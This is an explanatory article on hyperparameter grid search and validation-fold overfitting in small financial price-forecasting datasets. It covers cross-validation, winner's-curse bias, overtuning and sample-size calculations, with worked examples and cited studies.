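# Hyperparameter Grid Search on Small Financial Datasets: Overfitting to Validation Folds and Honest Model Selection in Price Forecasting

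## What does a grid search do in a price-forecasting study?

Grid search is a method for choosing the settings of a predictive model. The researcher lists a few candidate values for each setting, fits the model with every combination, scores each fitted model on data held back from the fitting, and keeps the combination with the best score. Standard software runs the procedure in a few lines of code, and people who build models to forecast share prices, exchange rates or commodity prices often use grid search.

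Price-forecasting studies usually have little data. Five years of trading yield about 1,250 daily prices for one share, and no more can be collected for that period. A grid search compares dozens or hundreds of versions of a model on a few hundred of those days. It always selects a best-scoring version, even if none can forecast prices.

### Parameters and hyperparameters

A model's parameters are the numbers that the fitting procedure works out from the data, such as the weights in a regression. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before the fitting starts. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes hyperparameters as inputs to the learning algorithm, along with the data, and parameters as its output. *Selecting Time-Series Hyperparameters with the Artificial Jackknife* (Pellegrino, 2020) gives two examples that are typical of forecasting, the strength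 of a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small and the number of past observations the model uses.

Why not let the fitting procedure choose these too? The penalty shows why. Penalised fitting looks for the parameters that minimise

training error + α × size of the parameters,

where α is the penalty strength. Whatever the parameters are, this sum is smallest when α is smallest. An algorithm free to pick α would therefore set it to the lowest permitted value on any dataset, and the penalty would no longer restrain anything, as Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, point out. Tree depth has the same problem. A decision tree sorts days into groups by a chain of yes-or-no questions, and with enough questions it can reproduce nearly every training day, so the training error almost always favours the deeper tree.

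The score that decides between hyperparameters has to come from other data. In the notation of Franceschi and colleagues, the problem is to find the λ that minimises

f(λ) = M(h, V), where h = A(D, λ).

Here λ is a configuration, meaning one combination of hyperparameter values. The learning algorithm A uses the training data D and the configuration λ to produce a fitted model h, and M measures the error of h on separate validation data V. The researcher therefore has to fit a model to get each value of f.

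### Training, validation and test data

A researcher might have 1,250 daily returns, where a return is the percentage change in price from one day's close to the next. The model predicts whether the next day's return will be positive. Its score is the hit rate, the share of days on which it gets the direction right. The researcher splits the returns into three consecutive blocks.

| Days | Block | Use |
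|---|---|---|
| 1–750 | Training | Fit the parameters of every configuration |
| 751–1,000 | Validation | Score the configurations and choose one |
| 1,001–1,250 | Test | Measure the chosen model, once |

The proportions are a compromise because more training days give better-fitted models but leave fewer days to score them on, which makes the scores noisier. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, gives typical shares of roughly 70%, 20% and 10%. With 1,250 days of data, a 10% test period would be 125 days, which is very few for measuring a hit rate.

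The third block, the test period, is needed because choosing settings also fits the model to data. When a researcher adjusts settings until the validation score looks good, information about the validation days leaks into the model, and the score no longer measures performance on new data. Repeated use would turn the test period into another validation set, so Scheidegger allows only one use, at the very end.

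Three blocks use up a lot of data, and the choice of configuration then depends on what happened in one particular year. The usual remedy is k-fold cross-validation. The researcher sets the test period aside, cuts the remaining data into k equal parts called folds, fits the model on all folds but one, and scores it on the fold left out. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been left out once, then averages the k scores to get the configuration's result. With 1,000 days and k = 5, each fold has 200 days, each fit uses 800, and the average covers all 1,000 days instead of 250. Each configuration now needs five fits. The gain in precision is also smaller than the extra days suggest, because any two training sets share 600 of their 800 days, and Bischl and colleagues warn that scores from overlapping training sets are not independent.

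Basic k-fold has a more serious defect for prices, which is that it treats the observations as independent draws whose order carries no information. In the example above, the first fold covers days 1 to 200, and the model that forecasts it is trained on days 201 to 1,000, which no trader would have seen yet. Shuffling the days before cutting the folds makes matters worse, since a validation day then has its immediate neighbours in the training set. According to *Cross-validation*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, shuffling news articles that are ordered by publication date is likely to produce an overfitted model and an inflated validation score, because the model is tested on articles artificially close in time to those it was trained on. Price series need folds that keep the days in order, and there are several ways to cut them, each with its own drawbacks.

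Pellegrino distinguishes three kinds of forecast. A forecast is in-sample if its target date falls within the period used to estimate the parameters, so that the parameters already carry information about that date. It is pseudo out-of-sample if the date comes after that period but still within the recorded data, and out-of-sample only if the date lies beyond the record. By these definitions, the validation and test scores in the running example are both pseudo out-of-sample, and out-of-sample forecasting begins on day 1,251. Pellegrino also notes that because the three-block design has only one estimation period and one validation period, the measured error can be too high or too low depending on which part of the history falls in each period.

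### The search, step by step

Suppose the model is a set of boosted trees, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The researcher wants to set three hyperparameters:

- tree depth: 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 levels
- penalty strength: 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100
- past days used: 5, 10, 15 or 20

That makes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 configurations. The search then runs as follows; the scores are invented.

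1. For every day the researcher assembles the inputs (the last 5 to 20 returns) and the label (whether the next return was positive). A few returns from before day 1 supply the inputs for the earliest days. If the inputs need rescaling, the mean and spread come from days 1 to 750 only.
2. The researcher fits the first configuration, say depth 1, penalty 0.01 and 5 past days, on the training block.
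3. The fitted model predicts the 250 validation days. It gets 130 right, a hit rate of 52.0%.
4. The same two steps, repeated for the other 99 configurations, give a list of 100 hit rates.
5. The best is depth 3, penalty 10 and 10 past days, with 142 days right, or 56.8%. The researcher keeps this configuration.
6. The researcher refits it on days 1 to 1,000, so that the most recent year also contributes to the parameters.
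7. The refitted model predicts the test period, once. It gets 128 of 250 days right, or 51.2%.

The fitting in step 2 minimises a smoother error than the hit rate, which jumps from one value to the next and gives an algorithm no slope to follow. The researcher uses the hit rate only to compare configurations. On 250 days it moves in steps of 0.4 percentage points, so ties are common and the researcher should choose a rule for breaking them in advance, such as taking the simpler model. A hit rate also means little without a benchmark. If the price rose on 53% of the validation days, a forecast of "up" every day scores 53%.

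The refit in step 6 produces a new model fitted on 1,000 days, and the test measures this model, not the one fitted on 750 days that scored 56.8%. If the researcher then trades with the configuration, it makes sense to refit on all 1,250 days, but that final model has no score of its own.

Software defaults determine some of these choices unless the researcher changes them. By default, scikit-learn's grid search tool, *GridSearchCV*, refits the model with the best settings on all the data passed to it, so the researcher has to leave out the test period. It scores settings by five-fold cross-validation without shuffling, and for an up-or-down target it also balances the share of "up" days across the folds. Neither scoring default keeps the training days before the validation days, so a researcher who wants the 750/250 split has to supply it.

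### How the grid grows

Each new hyperparameter multiplies the size of a grid by the number of values tried for it. Depth and penalty give 25 configurations, and adding the number of past days raises that to 100. Adding four values of the learning rate, which sets how much each new tree contributes, makes 400. Five values for the share of the data that each tree uses make 2,000, and five-fold cross-validation would then require 10,000 fits. In general, d hyperparameters with k values each give k to the power d configurations. Scheidegger describes a neural network with six hyperparameters and 3,072 configurations; at 30 minutes each, the search would take 64 days on one graphics processor.

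People who train large networks have to be selective about which configurations they try, because each run takes so much computing. A small tree model on 750 rows fits in a second or less on an ordinary laptop, so a grid of 2,000 configurations finishes within a morning. Computing time therefore hardly limits the size of the grid in price forecasting, but the number of validation days stays at 250 however many configurations are compared on them.

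### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

Random search draws configurations at random from the permitted ranges. Bergstra and Bengio showed in 2012 that it often does better than a grid for the same number of fits, because usually only a few hyperparameters make much difference. If penalty strength were the only one that mattered in the running example, the grid's 100 fits would test only five distinct penalties, whereas 100 random draws would test 100. Bischl and colleagues prefer random search to grid search and call it a surprisingly strong baseline. Scheidegger still teaches the argument in 2026, using an example with 60 fits and six hyperparameters, where a grid can test only about two values of each.

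Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to choose which configuration to try next. It fits a statistical model that predicts a score and an uncertainty for every untried configuration. It often picks the one with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a configuration should beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. A good predicted score and a large uncertainty both raise the expected improvement. Franceschi and colleagues recount a well-known success from 2018, in which Chen and colleagues described tuning the Go program AlphaGo this way and raising its self-play win rate from 50% to 66.5%.

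A price forecaster has only one history and cannot generate more data to measure a hit rate more exactly, as AlphaGo's developers could by playing more games. If the days are treated as independent, the standard error of a hit rate near one half on 250 days is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250), or about 3.2 percentage points. A configuration whose true hit rate is 51% will then score between 45% and 57% in about 19 validation years out of 20. Grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation all choose configurations by this noisy score. Bischl and colleagues observe that many search algorithms do not account for the noise or rely on the assumption that repeated splitting has averaged it out. Some Bayesian versions return the configuration with the best predicted score instead of the best observed one, which removes part of the effect of luck. Otherwise, a more efficient search mainly reaches high validation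 scores sooner, including those that are due to luck.

### Choosing a configuration and measuring a model

A forecaster has to choose a configuration and estimate how well the chosen model will do. Statisticians call the first problem model selection and the second model assessment, a distinction that *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) traces to Stone in 1974 and Geisser in 1975. The two are easy to confuse because, as *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) notes, researchers use cross-validation for both.

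Selection depends only on the order of the scores. If the validation year happened to be easy to predict and every configuration gained three points from it, the same one would still win, but its score would overstate its performance by three points, which matters for assessment. In *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, Wager (2019) analysed a simple setting in which, as the data grow, cross-validation reliably picks the more accurate of two models but gives no useful information about the error of either.

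In the running example, suppose two equally good configurations disagree on 40 of the 250 validation days. On the other 210 they are right or wrong together, so the gap between their scores depends only on those 40 days. Its standard deviation is √40 days, or about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 if the configurations were scored on separate 250-day periods. Using the same days therefore removes much of the noise from the comparison, but the remaining noise can still hide real differences. Wager's result concerns two models and an ever-growing sample, whereas neighbouring points on a grid of 100 may truly differ by a fraction of a percentage point, far less than 2.5.

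The winner's validation score is a worse answer to the second question than any other score on the list, because the researcher picked it for being high. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) calls its use as an error estimate naive, and the amount by which it overstates the winner's performance is the selection bias. In the example, the researcher should report the 51.2% from the test period, not the 56.8%. The test figure has no selection bias, but it is imprecise. With 250 test days, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 57%, a range that includes both a worthless model and a very good one. The test figure also doesn't show whether one of the other 99 configurations would have done better. To find out, the researcher would have to run them all on the test period, which would then become a second validation set.

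## Why does the winning configuration disappoint, and by how much?

In the running example, the winning configuration got 56.8% of the validation days right but only 51.2% of the test days. Picking the highest of 100 noisy scores is enough to produce a drop this large, even if the market hasn't changed and the code has no bugs. A short calculation shows how large a drop to expect.

### The best of many noisy scores

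Each validation score is a sum:

score = true hit rate + noise.

A configuration's score is the sum of its true hit rate and noise. The true hit rate is the share of days that the fitted model would get right over an unlimited run of similar days. The noise averages zero and has a standard error s, which is 3.2 percentage points for 250 days. If the researcher chooses a configuration before looking at the scores, its noise is as likely to be negative as positive, and its score is a fair estimate of its true hit rate. A grid search keeps the configuration with the highest score, so it tends to select one with positive noise.

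The effect is easiest to see on a grid where no configuration has skill and every true hit rate is 50%. The scores then differ only by noise, so the winner is the configuration with the largest positive error, as Arbuzov points out in *Decision System Engineering* (2026). Economists call this the winner's curse, after oil-lease auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the oil. With N independent configurations, the winner's score is too high by s × m_N on average, where m_N is the expected value of the largest of N standard normal draws.

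There is no simple formula for m_N, but we can derive an upper limit in four steps. Let "max" be the largest of the N noise terms, E the average over many repetitions, and t any positive number.

1. The exponential function curves upwards, so exp(t × E[max]) is at most E[exp(t × max)].
2. The exponential of the largest term is smaller than the sum of all N exponentials. For normal noise each of them averages exp(t²s²/2), so E[exp(t × max)] is at most N × exp(t²s²/2).
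3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max] ≤ (ln N)/t + ts²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/s, and there it equals s × √(2 ln N).

The limit does not require the noise terms to be independent, so it also covers configurations that resemble each other. The numbers below are for 250 validation days and no skill.

| Configurations (N) | m_N | Expected best score | Upper limit from √(2 ln N) |
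|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 51.8% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 57.9% | 59.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 60.2% | 61.8% |

The winner in the running example scored 56.8%, slightly below the expected best score among 100 independent coin-flippers. At least one of them would reach 56.8% in about 84% of validation years.

The inflation grows slowly with the size of the grid. Going from 10 to 100 configurations adds three points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds a little over two. Most of the inflation therefore comes from the first few dozen configurations, and cutting a grid from 1,000 to 100 still leaves the winner's score inflated. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so halving it takes four times as many days.

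The table assumes normal noise, which is a good approximation for a hit rate over 250 days. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved how much larger the bias can be with other kinds of noise. For ten independent scores with a standard error of 3.2 points, no distribution can inflate the best score by more than 6.7 points on average, compared with 4.9 for normal noise. This limit becomes very loose for large grids, reaching 22 points at 100 configurations.

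Rao, Fung and Rosales simulated the no-skill case in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation* (2008). They labelled 100 data points by coin flip, so every classifier had a true accuracy of exactly 50%. They then scored large numbers of randomly generated classifiers by leave-one-out cross-validation (k-fold with one point in each fold). The best of 10 classifiers scored 61.9% on average, the best of 100 scored 69.0%, and the best of 1,000 scored 74.8%. In one run with a million classifiers, the best reached 85.6%.

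These scores are higher than the formula gives for 100 independent predictions, where s would be 5 points and the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 would score 57.7%, 62.5% and 66.2%. The measured values all fit the formula if s is about 7.6 points. The likely reason is that leave-one-out predictions on one small dataset are not independent, since their classifiers share nearly all of their training points. A researcher who applies the simple standard error to a cross-validated hit rate may therefore underestimate the inflation.

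Rao and his co-authors also tried five small real datasets, fitting and selecting classifiers on one half of each and testing on the other. The selection halves held 55 to 364 examples. When they picked the best of 1,000 classifiers, its cross-validated accuracy was 3.4 to 13.0 percentage points higher than its test accuracy, and the gap was largest on the smallest dataset.

### When the configurations truly differ

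On most grids some configurations really are better than others, and part of the winner's lead is then deserved. Arbuzov handles this with the reliability of the scores, λ, which is the share of their variance that comes from true differences. The winner's score is too high by

s × √(1 − λ) × m_N.

Suppose the true hit rates of 100 configurations have a standard deviation of 1 point around an average of 51%, and their noise is independent. The variance of the true rates is 1 and that of the noise is 10, so λ is 1/11. On average, the winner scores 59.3% but has a true hit rate of 51.8%. This is better than the 51.0% expected from a random pick, but the configuration with the highest true hit rate averages 53.5%, so the search misses most of the available gain. The winner's score exceeds its true hit rate by 7.6 points on average.

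With 100 times as many validation days and the same grid, λ rises to 10/11, the winner's true hit rate averages 53.4%, and its score is only 0.2 points too high. But this would require 25,000 validation days, or about a century of trading.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated randomised experiments. The bias was largest with small samples, noisy outcomes and near-ties between the options, and small when one option was clearly best. Near-ties are normal on a grid because changing the penalty strength by one step often produces almost the same model.

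### Why 100 similar configurations count as fewer

Similar configurations make mostly the same forecasts, so chance raises or lowers their scores together, which reduces the inflation of the winning score. For hit rates near one half, the correlation between two scores is 2a − 1, where a is the share of days on which both configurations are right or both are wrong. If two configurations disagree on 40 of the 250 validation days, a is 0.84 and the correlation is 0.68.

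If every pair on the grid has this correlation, the noise in each score has a part common to all 100 configurations and a part of its own. The common part does not affect which one wins, so only the remaining 32% of the variance matters, and the expected inflation becomes

s × √(1 − 0.68) × m_N = 3.16 × 0.57 × 2.51 = 4.5 points.

The grid of 100 configurations inflates the best score about as much as eight independent configurations would. If no configuration in the grid has any skill, the best score should be about 54.5%.

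The common part averages out over many validation years, but the researcher has only one. In a lucky year all 100 scores are too high, including the best. With a correlation of 0.68 and no skill in any configuration, the best score is still at least 56.8% in over a fifth of searches and exceeds 59% in one search in 20. More than 20 independent configurations, not eight, would be needed to exceed 59% that often. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) defines the equivalent number of independent tries by matching a critical value of this kind. The effective number of configurations therefore depends on whether the researcher is measuring the average inflation or the chance of a very lucky result.

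Evidence from image classification suggests that the models on a real grid are similar. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They also trained 320 versions of one image network with randomly drawn hyperparameters, and these were also far more similar than would be expected by chance.

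Mania and colleagues then worked out how similarity between models changes the guarantees. Under the usual theory, if someone fixes a list of k models before seeing n test cases, none of the k scores will miss its true value by much more than √(ln k / n). Their version replaces k in the main term with a smaller number, which is how many reference models are needed for every model on the list to agree with suitable references on a large share of cases.

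Image classifiers agree partly because many photographs are easy. In the ImageNet comparison, all 66 classifiers got the same 27.8% of the images right. Next-day returns probably offer few easy cases, so two price models will agree mostly because they make the same forecasts, such as "up" on nearly every day. The researcher can measure how similar the configurations are by counting the agreements in their stored validation forecasts.

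Scoring every configuration on the same days is also the right choice when days are scarce. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight settings of one language model using a total of 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro test. When they scored each setting on its own eight questions, the best score exceeded the true accuracy of the best setting by 18.9 points on average. Scoring all eight settings on the same 64 questions reduced the excess to 3.1 points. Much of this reduction comes from using eight times as many questions per setting, which cuts the noise by a factor of 2.8, and sharing the questions reduces the excess further.

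### An inflated score and a worse choice

An inflated score does not by itself mean that the search made a bad choice. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, separate the harmless kind of error from the harmful kind. They write G(θ) for the true error of a model with hyperparameters θ, and g(θ; D) for the estimate of it from a finite sample D. Averaged over samples, the squared error of the estimate has two parts:

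E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + E[(g − E[g])²].

The expected squared error of a validation estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is how wrong the estimate is on average, and variance measures how much it changes from one sample to the next. A bias that is the same for all configurations doesn't affect their ranking, but variance can. On a single sample, the configuration with the lowest estimated error can be far from the one with the lowest true error.

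Cawley and Talbot conclude that when scores are used to choose between configurations, low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias. People often recommend leave-one-out cross-validation because it is almost unbiased, but its high variance can make it a poor way to pick hyperparameters. Variance also causes the selection bias in the winner's score. In the no-skill example, every score is an unbiased estimate, but the best one is still eight points too high.

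Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give formal definitions for what can go wrong during a search. Let λ\* be the configuration with the lowest validation error at a given moment, which they call the incumbent. Let val(λ) be the validation error of a configuration and test(λ) its true error. At any point in the search:

- **Meta-overfitting** is test(λ\*) − val(λ\*), the gap between the incumbent's true error and its validation error.
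- **Overtuning** is test(λ\*) minus the lowest true error among all incumbents so far, including the present one.
- **Test regret** is test(λ\*) minus the lowest true error among all configurations tried so far, whether or not they ever led.

A fourth quantity, oracle test regret, compares the incumbent with the best configuration in the whole search space. Researchers usually cannot compute it because the search does not evaluate every configuration in that space.

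The running example shows how the quantities differ. The true hit rates below, like the scores, are invented, and nobody could observe them in practice. The error is one minus the hit rate, so the gaps are the same size in either measure.

| Order tried | Validation hit rate | True hit rate | Position in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 52.0% | 51.0% | First leader |
| 17th | 54.4% | 52.5% | Takes the lead |
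| 54th | 56.8% | 51.5% | Takes the lead and wins |
| 70th | 54.0% | 53.0% | Never leads |

At the end of the search, meta-overfitting is the winner's validation hit rate minus its true hit rate, or 56.8 − 51.5 = 5.3 points. Overtuning is 52.5 − 51.5 = 1.0 point, because an earlier leader had a true hit rate of 52.5%. Test regret is 53.0 − 51.5 = 1.5 points, because the 70th configuration had a true hit rate of 53.0%. If the winner's true hit rate had also been 53.0%, meta-overfitting would have been 3.8 points, with no overtuning or regret. Schneider and colleagues prove that overtuning requires some incumbent to have a gap between its validation and true error, but such a gap often exists without overtuning.

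Meta-overfitting is broader than selection bias because it includes every cause of the gap in a particular run, such as an easy validation year. Overtuning, unlike test regret, depends on the order in which configurations are tried, which is arbitrary on a grid. If the software had tried the 54th configuration first, that configuration would have led throughout and overtuning would have been zero, although the researcher would have finished with the same model.

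To compare searches on different problems, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the first one. In the table, this relative overtuning is 1.0/1.5, or 0.67, so the search lost two thirds of the improvement it had found. A value above 1 means the final configuration is worse than the one the search started with, which they call severe.

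### Experiments on searching too hard

In 2010, Cawley and Talbot looked for these effects in an artificial classification problem, where they could measure the true error as accurately as they liked. They used kernel ridge regression, a penalised regression that predicts a new point from its similarity to the training points. They drew 1,000 samples of 64 points each. For each sample, an optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error.

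Averaged over the 1,000 samples, the cross-validation error fell throughout the 100 steps. The true error also fell at first, but it began to rise slowly after 30 to 40 steps, when the optimiser was fitting chance features of the 64 points. The rise was small on average but substantial for one sample plotted separately. The method could do well, since with 4,096 training points and hyperparameters chosen on the true error, it misclassified 12.5% of cases, close to the lowest possible rate of about 12.4%.

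In another experiment, they ran an ordinary grid search with one fixed training set of 256 points, a fine grid over two hyperparameters, and 100 different validation sets of 64 points each. Averaged over all 100 sets, the validation scores closely matched the true pattern, with a single best region. The scores on individual validation sets had several low points in different places, and the selected models ranged from far too simple to far too complicated. With 256 validation points, the selected settings were much closer to the true best.

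A validation year of 250 days is about as long as the larger of these sets, but it may separate price-forecasting configurations less well than 64 examples separated the settings in this experiment. On the artificial problem, a good model was right seven times in eight, and a bad setting lowered accuracy by many percentage points. In price forecasting, the true differences between configurations may be a fraction of a percentage point.

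Cawley and Talbot also compared two versions of the method on 13 real datasets. The simple version uses one distance scale for all inputs, while the flexible version uses a separate scale for each. The flexible version is equivalent to the simple one when all its scales are equal, so with ideal hyperparameters it could never do worse. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets.

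The "heart" dataset has 170 training cases and 13 inputs. On it, the simple version has two hyperparameters to tune and the flexible one has 14. The flexible version had the better selection score, with a sum of squared leave-one-out errors of 37.0 compared with 42.6, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. Choosing by the selection score would therefore have led to a test error about six percentage points higher.

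The flexible version was significantly better on only one dataset, "image", which had 1,300 training cases, the most of the 13. More hyperparameters can therefore help, but they also give the search more ways to fit noise, and a small sample does little to prevent this.

These experiments used a method that was more popular in 2010 than it is now, so current models may behave differently. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints* (2026) reports mixed results from tuning models that predict the depth of cuts made by an abrasive water jet. Each of six models had 60 trials of Bayesian optimisation, with about 16 validation points in each fold. Tuning reduced the typical error of gradient-boosted trees and of support vector regression by 0.08 to 0.09 mm. It raised the error of a two-stage model, which combines a physical formula with a statistical correction, from 0.432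 mm with the default settings to 0.504 mm.

### How often does tuning end with a worse choice?

To find out how common the problem is beyond single examples, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs that recorded both a validation and a test score for every configuration. The runs used random search or a fixed grid, and the models included penalised linear regression, boosted trees and neural networks.

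They found no overtuning in about 60% of the runs they could measure. About 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1, so those runs lost less than a tenth of the available improvement. About 10% had severe overtuning and ended with a configuration worse than the first one tried.

These shares exclude about 38.5% of all runs. When tuning brings almost no true improvement, calculating relative overtuning means dividing by a number close to zero, so the analysis left out every run in which the best incumbent improved on the first by less than 0.001, which for accuracy is a tenth of a percentage point. The excluded group matters in price forecasting because a grid of configurations with little or no skill belongs in it. Such a search has hardly any true improvement to lose, but the winner's score can still be several points too high.

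Overtuning also varied widely across the collections. One, with neural networks on four regression datasets, showed almost none. In two others, more than half of the runs overtuned, and more than 15% did so severely. One of these two was a designed experiment with datasets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 rows, the sizes closest to a few years of daily prices.

Schneider and colleagues used this experiment to find out what makes overtuning more likely. It consists of 14,400 searches of 500 random configurations each, on ten datasets with a binary target. They fitted one statistical model to the odds that a search has any overtuning, and another to the relative overtuning in searches that have some. The table converts their coefficients into ratios, so 0.5 means half and 2 means double.

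| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size when present |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rows instead of 500 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 5,000 rows instead of 500 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of a single split | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | 2.06 | 0.80 |
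| Neural network instead of Elastic Net | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| XGBoost instead of Elastic Net | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of Elastic Net | 5.0 | 15 |

Log loss is a score for predicted probabilities that penalises confident mistakes. ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Elastic Net is a penalised linear model, while XGBoost and CatBoost are boosted trees. More data and more thorough resampling both help, as the formula for s suggests, but the choice of learner matters more than either. The very large ratios for boosted trees may be partly due to the measure, because relative overtuning looks large whenever there is little to gain from tuning.

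The effect of the metric is harder to interpret, because searches that used accuracy overtuned a little less often than those that used log loss but lost more than twice as much when they did. The hit rate in the running example is an accuracy, so it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same and discards information that could help to separate two similar models.

Longer searches were more likely to overtune, although the effect levelled off well before the 500th configuration. Schneider and colleagues tested several remedies, and more careful resampling worked most reliably.

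In the same experiment, for XGBoost with 500 rows, accuracy as the metric and a single 80/20 split, the winner's validation accuracy was about 4.2 points above its test accuracy, based on the fitted averages. Its test regret was about 1.5 points. Most of the disappointment therefore came from the inflated validation score, and a smaller part from picking a worse configuration than the best one tried.

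The 4.2-point gap is also much smaller than the formula gives for independent configurations. If accuracy was around 80%, the standard error on the 100 validation rows was 4 points, and 500 independent configurations would have inflated the winner's validation score by about 12 points. Similarity between the configurations probably explains most of the difference. The researchers also refitted each model on all 500 rows before testing it, which narrows the gap.

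All of these datasets are tabular, their rows have no order in time, and the test rows come from the same source as the validation rows. The percentages therefore show how often noise alone misleads a search. They don't apply to a price series, where the best configuration may also change between validation and test.

### Why competitions with large test sets show little overfitting

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) provides serious evidence on the other side. It covers 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where thousands of people compete to build the best predictive model. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into two parts. Competitors see their score on the public part after every submission and can keep adjusting their models to improve it. The private part decides the final ranking, and competitors don't see their score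 on it until the end. If they were overfitting to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

Roelofs and colleagues found very little overfitting. In nearly all competitions the private scores rose along with the public ones, even though the most popular contest received 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting ought to be worst, some contests had a gap between public and private scores, but it was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy.

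This agrees with the formula, given the size of the test sets. The public part of the most popular contest had 249,344 cases, so s was at most 0.1 points. Even if all 35,000 submissions had been independent and equally good, the best public score would have been only about 0.4 points too high. On 250 trading days, the same number of independent configurations would inflate the best score by about 13 points.

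*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) makes the same point about machine learning in general. The error of a score on an untouched test set shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Test sets usually have at least ten thousand, so the error is small as long as nobody adapts their models to earlier results. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for guarding against overfitting to a reused test set, which for daily prices would mean a validation block of 40 years.

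The exceptions on Kaggle resemble price forecasting more than the typical contests do. Among 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One had a public test set of 90 cases, and two others had private sets of 100 and 209. A fourth had about 4,000 cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated these contests as outliers rather than evidence of overfitting, because small test sets make both scores noisy and the gaps were smaller among the best submissions. That is reasonable for a study of machine learning as a whole, but these are the relevant contests for someone with 250 validation days, and they show that public scores from small test sets are unreliable.

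*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) also finds that the effect depends on the amount of data. It uses 36,000 trained models to measure how much reported accuracy rises when researchers choose hyperparameters on the test set. Each search tried 30 random configurations. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with 60,000 examples, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on the smallest language task, which had 2,767 examples.

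The ranking of the eight model types hardly changed as long as all of them had the same advantage, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set harms comparisons less than textbooks suggest. But they averaged the ranking over 30 runs with different splits of the data. On one of the language tasks, two runs ordered about 7 of the 28 pairs of model types differently, even without tuning on the test set. A price forecaster has only one history and therefore gets only one such ranking. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together during the search, with only small gaps between them.

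All of this evidence comes from data where the validation and test cases are samples from the same source. Among Kaggle's accuracy contests, the largest gap was in one on recognising surfaces from a robot's sensor data, which broke this condition because its public and private parts were not a random split. A validation year and the test year that follows it are never a random split either. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that differences between datasets are now a more pressing problem than the repeated use of test sets.

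## Why are price data harder than other small datasets?

Daily returns are harder to model because even good forecasts of them barely beat chance, neighbouring observations are related, and the market changes while the data accumulate. In most of the experiments above, by contrast, the rows came from one unchanging source, and a good model was right much more often than a bad one.

### Weak signal

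Suppose a configuration has a true hit rate of 52%. The standard error of a hit rate near one half on n days is 50/√n percentage points. The lead of 2 points over a coin equals two standard errors when

2 = 2 × 50/√n, so √n = 50 and n = 2,500.

That is ten years of trading, twice the record in the running example. Even then, the measured hit rate would fall below the two-standard-error mark half the time. On 250 validation days, a configuration with this much skill would score below 50% about a quarter of the time.

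Telling two similar configurations apart is even harder. Suppose one has a true hit rate one percentage point higher than the other's, and their predictions differ on 20% of days.

1. In 250 validation days they disagree on about 50. The forecast is either up or down, so exactly one of them is right on each of those days.
2. A lead of one point over all days is a lead of 1/0.20 = 5 points on the days of disagreement. The better configuration is right on 52.5% of them and the other on 47.5%.
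3. The better one therefore wins 26.25 of the 50 days on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.525 × 0.475), or 3.5 days.
4. To be selected it must win more than 25. Its average is 1.25 days above that, or 0.35 standard deviations, which gives a probability of about 64%.

Choosing at random would give a 50% chance of picking the better configuration. Raising that chance from 64% to 95% would take about 5,400 validation days, or more than 21 years. If the true difference between the configurations were five points, as it might be on an easier problem, 250 cases would be enough to pick the better one 96% of the time.

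Published results suggest that a 52% hit rate is a generous assumption for daily returns. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) tested many models on daily returns from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. In the United States, the boosted-tree model CatBoost got the direction right about 51% of the time. Chronos, a large forecasting network, reached 51.36% when trained from scratch on financial data. At a true hit rate of 51%, the calculation above gives a required sample of 10,000 days.

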